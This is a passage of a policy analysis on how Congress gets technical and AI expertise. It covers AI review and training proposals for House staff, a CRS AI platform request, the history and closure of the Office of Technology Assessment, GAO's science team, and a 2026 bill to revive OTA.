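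The House puts all technology that suppliers submit through the same assessment, whatever its risk. To speed up reviews, Wilson wants the CAO to hire more reviewers and sort submissions by risk. Minor updates to approved software would get a quick check, while tools that handle sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full review. Sorting by risk is a sound idea, but AI products make it harder. For example, an update might let a chatbot that previously only drafted text read an aide's email and send replies. Reviewers would need to classify updates by the abilities they add, or the quick check would let through some of the riskiest changes.

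### The dispute over an AI platform for CRS

Wilson also objected to a much larger AI request. In her account, the acting Librarian of Congress asked the subcommittee on March 6 for $5.4 million for a platform on which CRS could train models with confidential congressional data. He also said that CRS could not tolerate a single bad citation or hallucination, and that the Library was therefore approaching AI "very cautiously." Wilson argued that no AI system can be perfectly accurate, and that if the Library insisted on perfect accuracy, it would buy an expensive platform and leave it unused.

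Her reply is persuasive for bill summaries. A CRS analyst can have a model draft a summary of a ten-page bill, then check it against the original. A careful reader can catch the likely errors, such as a missing exception or a "may" changed to "shall." Human authors make these mistakes too, and Wilson says that CRS has a backlog of thousands of bills with no summary. A checked draft with an occasional flaw is more useful to Congress than no summary. A model helps less with a bill of several hundred pages, because checking the draft might take almost as long as writing one.

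Legal citations need a stricter standard. If a CRS memo on an agency's power to regulate AI models cited a court case that does not exist, and a member relied on it in a hearing, the accuracy of the rest of the memo would not excuse the mistake. The Library can reasonably insist on zero invented cases, even with an imperfect model, because someone can look up every citation in a legal database before the memo goes out. An attorney must still read the cases, because a lookup won't catch a real case that fails to support the memo's claim.

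It is therefore reasonable to expect perfection from this part of the finished memo, but not from the model. Wilson's report of the acting Librarian's remarks does not make clear whether he meant the memo or the model. He had not ruled out AI, since he was also asking for money to use it.

Wilson's stronger argument is against custom models that take years to procure, since commercial ones would overtake them before anyone at CRS could use them. CRS could instead run a commercial model on a secure system, have it look up relevant documents for each question, and replace it whenever a better one came out. This would also avoid training a model on confidential requests, which risks revealing one office's questions to another. Wilson does not discuss confidentiality in her testimony, however, and the Library would need a secure system either way.

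Wilson and CRS may disagree less than her testimony suggests. Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI*, an undated machine-written summary of a House hearing, reports that CRS planned to build workflow tools first and would train its own model only if the Library funded it. The amounts differ from those in Wilson's account, so this may have been a separate request. Wilson discussed why Congress needs custom-built AI tools on the Highway to Hill podcast. That is consistent with her testimony if the tools run on commercial models.

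Neither approach would remove all of CRS's delays. According to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, CRS sometimes waits anywhere from hours to weeks for the Government Publishing Office to publish a document before analyzing it, even when the text is already available elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office starts from any official copy it can find, and CRS could do the same without buying software.

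### Does AI training build policy expertise?

C-TECH would teach staff to use AI, which is only one of the three kinds of technical capacity Congress needs. The uses Wilson described to Tews illustrate the gap. Staff ask chatbots to suggest acronyms for bills, explain complicated policy in everyday language, and translate information about federal services for constituents.

Many staff also need advice on AI policy itself. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional aides come to him and say, "my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further direction. The need for policy advice predates AI chatbots. In a 2016 survey that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, 81% of senior staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

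Training could still improve AI law indirectly. An aide who saves three hours a week on letters could spend that time reading about AI regulation, though the office might assign more letters instead. Wilson offers no evidence on which is more likely. C-TECH is easier to justify as a way to make offices more efficient and stop staff from misusing AI than as a way to improve AI law.

The Foundation has a stake in this argument because it provides similar training. That experience helps it see the need but also skews its evidence. Wilson says that staff in every session she has taught on Capitol Hill report feeling behind, but those sessions take place in offices that invited her, which are probably more likely than others to want help. A survey of all House offices would measure demand better.

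The financial conflict of interest looks small. Wilson asked for no money for the Foundation, and a House office with its own trainers would take over some of the Foundation's work. The Foundation might still gain influence if C-TECH hired Foundation staff or adopted its materials. Open hiring and public training materials would remove most of that risk.

### Fellows and industry ties

Fellowships can supply the policy and technical knowledge that C-TECH would not. TechCongress places computer scientists and engineers as advisers in Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship does the same for specialists in emerging technology. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for conservatives, and Hammond says the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right.

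Critics told Transformer that such programs too often have links to the technology industry. Schmidt Futures, which supported the TechCongress digital service pilot, was the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The Foundation for American Innovation also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Such a link does not show that a fellow's advice is biased. A former engineer may be the only person in the office who can tell when a company is exaggerating. The risk is greatest when a fellow helps write rules for a past funder or likely future employer. An office can reduce it by asking about those ties and assigning the work to someone else. Kosar sees the fellowships as broadly positive. TechCongress wants Congress eventually to hire technologists itself. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds both TechCongress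 and POPVOX Foundation, says the program will have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it.

### What Congress has adopted

Congress has not passed the FY2027 bill, so it has not funded any of Wilson's three requests. None of the 18 amendments that the Congressional Research Service lists from the House committee's markup would create C-TECH or the experimentation fund. The amendment that added report language on staff retention also covered a project to improve the software that offices use to answer constituents. Another stopgap bill would probably delay any new office, since stopgaps normally fund only existing programs.

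Some smaller steps that required little or no new money resemble what the Foundation wants. Wilson asked the CAO to publish its technology requirements and explain how suppliers can submit products. First Branch Forecast's *Leveling Up Congressional Modernization* reports that the CAO has posted guidance for vendors and a page where they can pitch their products, and credits recommendations from the House's select committee on modernization. FedScoop reports that an earlier spending package directed the CAO to update two House committees quarterly on its AI progress.

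## CRS, GAO's science team and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment

A staffer who uses AI well still needs someone to ask when a bill depends on a technical question. CRS and GAO's science team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), answer many of these questions today. A group of House members and several outside organizations want to bring back OTA, the agency that once did this work full-time.

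### How OTA worked

Congress depended on the executive branch for technical advice, so it created OTA in 1972. The experts who testified about a new program were often the people who would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher told the House that year that federal agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned."

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA and appointed its director. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the 1972 law allowed OTA to start an assessment only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or the director proposed it after consulting the board. A chair could make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members could not request assessments on their own.

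OTA's staff then defined the question, gathered evidence and assembled a panel of experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another. After outside review, the report set out Congress's options and the likely effects of each, without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2006 that many members want this because they would rather weigh the options themselves than be told what to do. The National Academies, which also advise Congress on science, generally aim for a consensus recommendation.

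OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. It received about $22 million for FY1995, its last full year, but Congress took back $0.7 million of that. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, and contractors supplied much additional expertise.

### Why Congress closed it

A new Republican majority ended OTA's funding in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds Congress, mainly argued that OTA was redundant because CRS and GAO had their own science staff and "can do the same thing as OTA." Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists, that CRS was busy with members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts. Inouye was mostly right. Both agencies lost more than a quarter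 of their staff over the next two decades, and GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002.

Critics also said OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, complained that too many arrived after Congress had decided. Supporters answered that OTA's staff also testified, briefed members and wrote shorter papers. That is a fair reply, although an informal briefing could not be as authoritative as a reviewed report.

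The charge of partisanship went back to the 1970s, when a newspaper columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over OTA, and the Republican vice chair of its board quit. The charge resurfaced in 1984 over an OTA paper on President Reagan's planned missile shield. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the program. OTA's director had three analysts review the paper, and they advised him to keep it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed. Heritage nevertheless judged OTA's quality controls as careful as GAO's.

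Supporters of a revival disagree about why OTA closed. Erica Goldman argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA earned the trust of both parties but closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. The Federation is a science policy nonprofit that maintains an archive of OTA's reports. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) blames the closure on Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and a conservative movement that resented independent advice.

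If Goldman is right, a new office could protect itself by serving more members and answering faster, but on Moran's account no redesign would save it from a hostile majority. Packard praised OTA's staff while closing the agency, which suggests indifference more than hostility. But other Republicans were hostile, including Senator Jesse Helms, who called OTA's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted."

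### What CRS and STAA do now

CRS serves every member quickly and on a wide range of subjects, and its reports, like OTA's, set out options without choosing one. Its analysts mostly explain existing law and research. They do not normally spend a year gathering new evidence on one technology with a panel of outside experts. In 1995, Senate appropriators warned that merging OTA into CRS would substantially harm CRS.

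GAO took on that longer work gradually. In 2001 appropriators told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO consulted 35 outside experts for a study of biometric technology at the border. It completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. In January 2019 it created STAA, after appropriators encouraged it to reorganize its science work (GAO 2019).

STAA had 49 staff in 2019 and 129 by 2022. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a report to Congress on this work, projected that the team would reach 175 in 2025, including 42 people with PhDs. GAO's budget has not grown since then, so STAA is unlikely to be much larger today. The table shows its main products, as GAO counted them in early 2025.

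| STAA product | What Congress gets | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Technical consultation | Comments on draft bills, data analysis or help with a hearing, in as little as 24 hours | More than 90 in 2024 |
| Science & Tech Spotlight | A two-page explainer, usually written in three months | 53 since 2019 |
| Technology assessment | An in-depth study of a technology, with policy options | 32 since 2019 |
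| Audit | An evaluation of a federal science program, with recommendations to the agency | 67 since 2019 |

One STAA assessment of AI forecasting for storms, floods and wildfires found that machine learning can make forecasts faster and better, but that a lack of data can make them less accurate in rural areas and that some people do not trust the forecasts. It gave policymakers five options, including closing gaps in the data. A staffer writing a weather bill could use the assessment to decide whether to fund more sensors or better software.

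STAA also published two assessments of generative AI in 2024. In 2023 and 2024, its specialists and others at GAO advised eight committees and five members on 17 draft bills, many about AI. They commented on several AI bills for one committee over six months, sometimes overnight.

### Does GAO's audit culture slow STAA?

STAA is part of GAO, whose main job is auditing. *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021) supported the team but reported critics' view that its greatest challenge would be getting its work cleared through GAO's bureaucracy. Technology advisers often have to give a best guess about something nobody can yet prove, whereas auditors need evidence that will stand up when a federal agency disputes a finding.

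GAO's record counters part of this criticism. By February 2025 it had responded to every request from Congress on science and technology and was producing shorter assessments so it could release them sooner. GAO also says it has "substantially closed" the gaps in support that the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies government, found in 2019. But GAO is judging its own work, and its best evidence of speed comes from consultations and two-page explainers. The critics' concern applies most to full assessments, which go through more review.

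GAO also gives requests and legal mandates from Congress priority over studies it starts itself. It often starts technology assessments itself, to serve several committees at once, so a surge of audit requests could delay these assessments even if the review process were quick.

STAA's legal position is weaker than OTA's was. As of 2020, Congress had directed GAO's technology assessments only through the reports that accompany spending bills, and no statute required them. The top post at GAO is now vacant, and whoever fills it could therefore shrink the program without breaking the law.

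### The October 2026 bill

On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, is the lead sponsor. Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster joined him, as did one Republican, Jay Obernolte, who also worked on the AI framework released in June.

*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would also report on important trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge, but many would leave before an 18-month study was finished, so the office would also need permanent staff. It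 would have to prevent visitors from industry from working on questions that affect their employers.

The bill provides no money. Supporters' most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's final budget adjusted for inflation. At GAO's average cost of about $270,000 per employee, that would pay for 22 people. The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA without this bill by funding it and appointing a board. Funding has been harder to get. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final spending act left it out.

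Sponsors say Congress needs advice that does not come from industry. "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future," Takano said in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn gives the example of a draft bill that AI lobbyists were circulating. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A staffer might find those numbers reasonable, but an independent expert could point out which serious accidents would fall below them and how hard it would be to prove that a risk was imminent.

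The main argument against the bill is the one Packard made in 1995, and it is stronger now because GAO has since gained a large science team, STAA, which can answer some questions in a day, well inside the new office's two-week limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* replies that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs and CRS has to cover every subject, while the new office would work only on technology and offer both quick answers and long studies. This describes CRS and most of GAO well, but STAA already offers quick answers and long studies. A new office would add a bipartisan board and a staff with no auditing duties.

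Opponents have also objected to the cost, to creating another bureaucracy, and to OTA's reputation for bias. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, considered these objections in its 2018 report *Bring in the Nerds* and still concluded that reviving OTA was the easiest way for Congress to improve its knowledge of technology. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported a different doubt from a 2006 hearing. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who had supported OTA, said there that Congress often had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it, which a new office would not change.

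The bill will very likely lapse when this Congress ends in early January. A 2022 version died in committee (LegiScan, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2022). The sponsors could try again under a Democratic House majority, since four of the five are Democrats. But Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, included no plan to rebuild Congress's capacity in his stated priorities (Lenhart, *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, 2026).

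### The rival designs

Graves and Lips would keep the work at GAO but give STAA its own line in the annual spending bill and a guarantee of research independence. STAA would then relate to GAO much as CRS relates to the Library of Congress. A separate line would stop GAO's leaders from quietly moving the money elsewhere, but it would also make STAA easier for Congress to cut.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes a new unit inside STAA, GAO's science team. The hub would build lasting relationships between researchers and ordinary members of Congress, set up advisory councils, and start with subjects such as AI on which the parties have not yet taken fixed positions. Its staff of about 100, which the proposal calls small, would be more than half of STAA's projected size and would cost about $27 million a year at GAO's average cost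 per employee.

Tudor and Warner's Belfer Center brief calls for a Congressional Futures Office, a new body inside Congress that would help members find and use expertise that already exists. They propose it because they think Congress mainly lacks the ability to absorb outside knowledge. In *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, Tudor (2026) later argued for reviving OTA.

| Design | Independence | Speed | Cost | Political durability |
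|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAA with its own budget line | Protected funds and research, but still under GAO's head | Some answers within a day; long studies might clear review sooner | Mostly money GAO already spends | Has users now, but a separate line is easier to cut |
| Hub inside STAA | Under GAO's head | Expert contacts in place before questions arrive | About $27 million a year | Could win over ordinary members, but shares GAO's political fights |
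| Congressional Futures Office | A separate body inside Congress | Depends on how quickly it can draw on outside experts | New money | Would start with no users |
| New OTA | A separate agency with a board from both parties | Two weeks for a question; long studies possible | $6 million in the latest request | Has a law behind it, but Congress has closed it once |

No design is best on all four counts. A separate agency is free of GAO's disputes with the White House, but Congress can close it by deleting one budget line, as it did in 1995. STAA is harder to abolish because it is part of a much larger agency that Congress also uses for other work. It already has staff, so extra money would produce results sooner there than at a new office that still has to hire a director.

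In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Schuman and Graves (2020) prefer having both GAO's science team (STAA) and a new OTA, each specializing in different work. Congress would then have a second source of advice if either party lost trust in one agency, but only if it funded both. With $6 million, a new OTA could do little that STAA does not already do.

In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration suggested the more modest step of strengthening the science teams at CRS and GAO and adding a science adviser for Congress. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress was already investing in GAO, so its report is not evidence against a revival. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would create the adviser's office. The leaders of the two chambers would choose the adviser from six CRS and STAA employees.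 The office would answer members' questions. It would also put experts inside committees by helping them hire technical staff and lending them its own. The bill's weak point is the adviser's job security, since either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution, and one who angered the majority in either chamber might not last long.

### What the Foundation has said

POPVOX Foundation does not appear to have taken a public position on OTA's revival, STAA or the October bill. The bill's sponsors and groups such as the Federation of American Scientists and R Street make the case for bringing OTA back.

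In her 2026 testimony, Wilson compared C-TECH to CRS, the Congressional Budget Office and GAO, which she described as bodies Congress created when it saw a gap in its resources. She did not mention OTA, although it is the one support agency Congress created specifically for technology. She also did not name STAA, and the only GAO technical staff she mentioned were those of the Innovation Lab, a 15-person group that builds data tools.

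This silence does not imply opposition, since C-TECH and a new OTA would do different jobs and the Foundation could consistently support both. Harris's call to restore the support agencies' budgets would also help STAA, which is funded through GAO, but it is not an argument for any of the rival designs.

### A two-day question and a year-long study

Suppose a House committee is drafting a bill that requires safety tests for any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Two days before the vote, a lobbyist warns the committee's staff that the threshold will miss some of the most capable models, and the staff need to know whether that is true.

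A STAA specialist could read the draft and explain that developers also improve models after the main training run, through further training or by letting a model use more computing power on each problem, so a threshold that counts only the main run would miss some of those gains. CRS could meanwhile find out how existing laws define the models they cover and explain how the committee could delegate the definition to an agency. The proposed Congressional Office of Technology might also help, but an answer that took the full two weeks would arrive after the vote.

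The committee then wants to know whether safety tests reliably predict how models behave after release. Someone would have to interview developers and independent testers, compare test results with later incidents, and have outside experts review the findings. STAA, or a new OTA once it had permanent staff, could do this as a technology assessment. CRS could summarize the published research much sooner, but would probably not collect new evidence.

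Developers would replace their models several times during a year-long study, so the committee should ask about testing methods, which change more slowly than the scores of particular models, and request briefings while the study is under way.

C-TECH could not answer either question, because it would have nobody to judge a technical claim in a bill or run a study. Its trainers could show the committee's staff how to have a chatbot compare the threshold with those in other bills, and how to check the result for errors, but the staff would still have to ask STAA whether the chatbot's answer was right.
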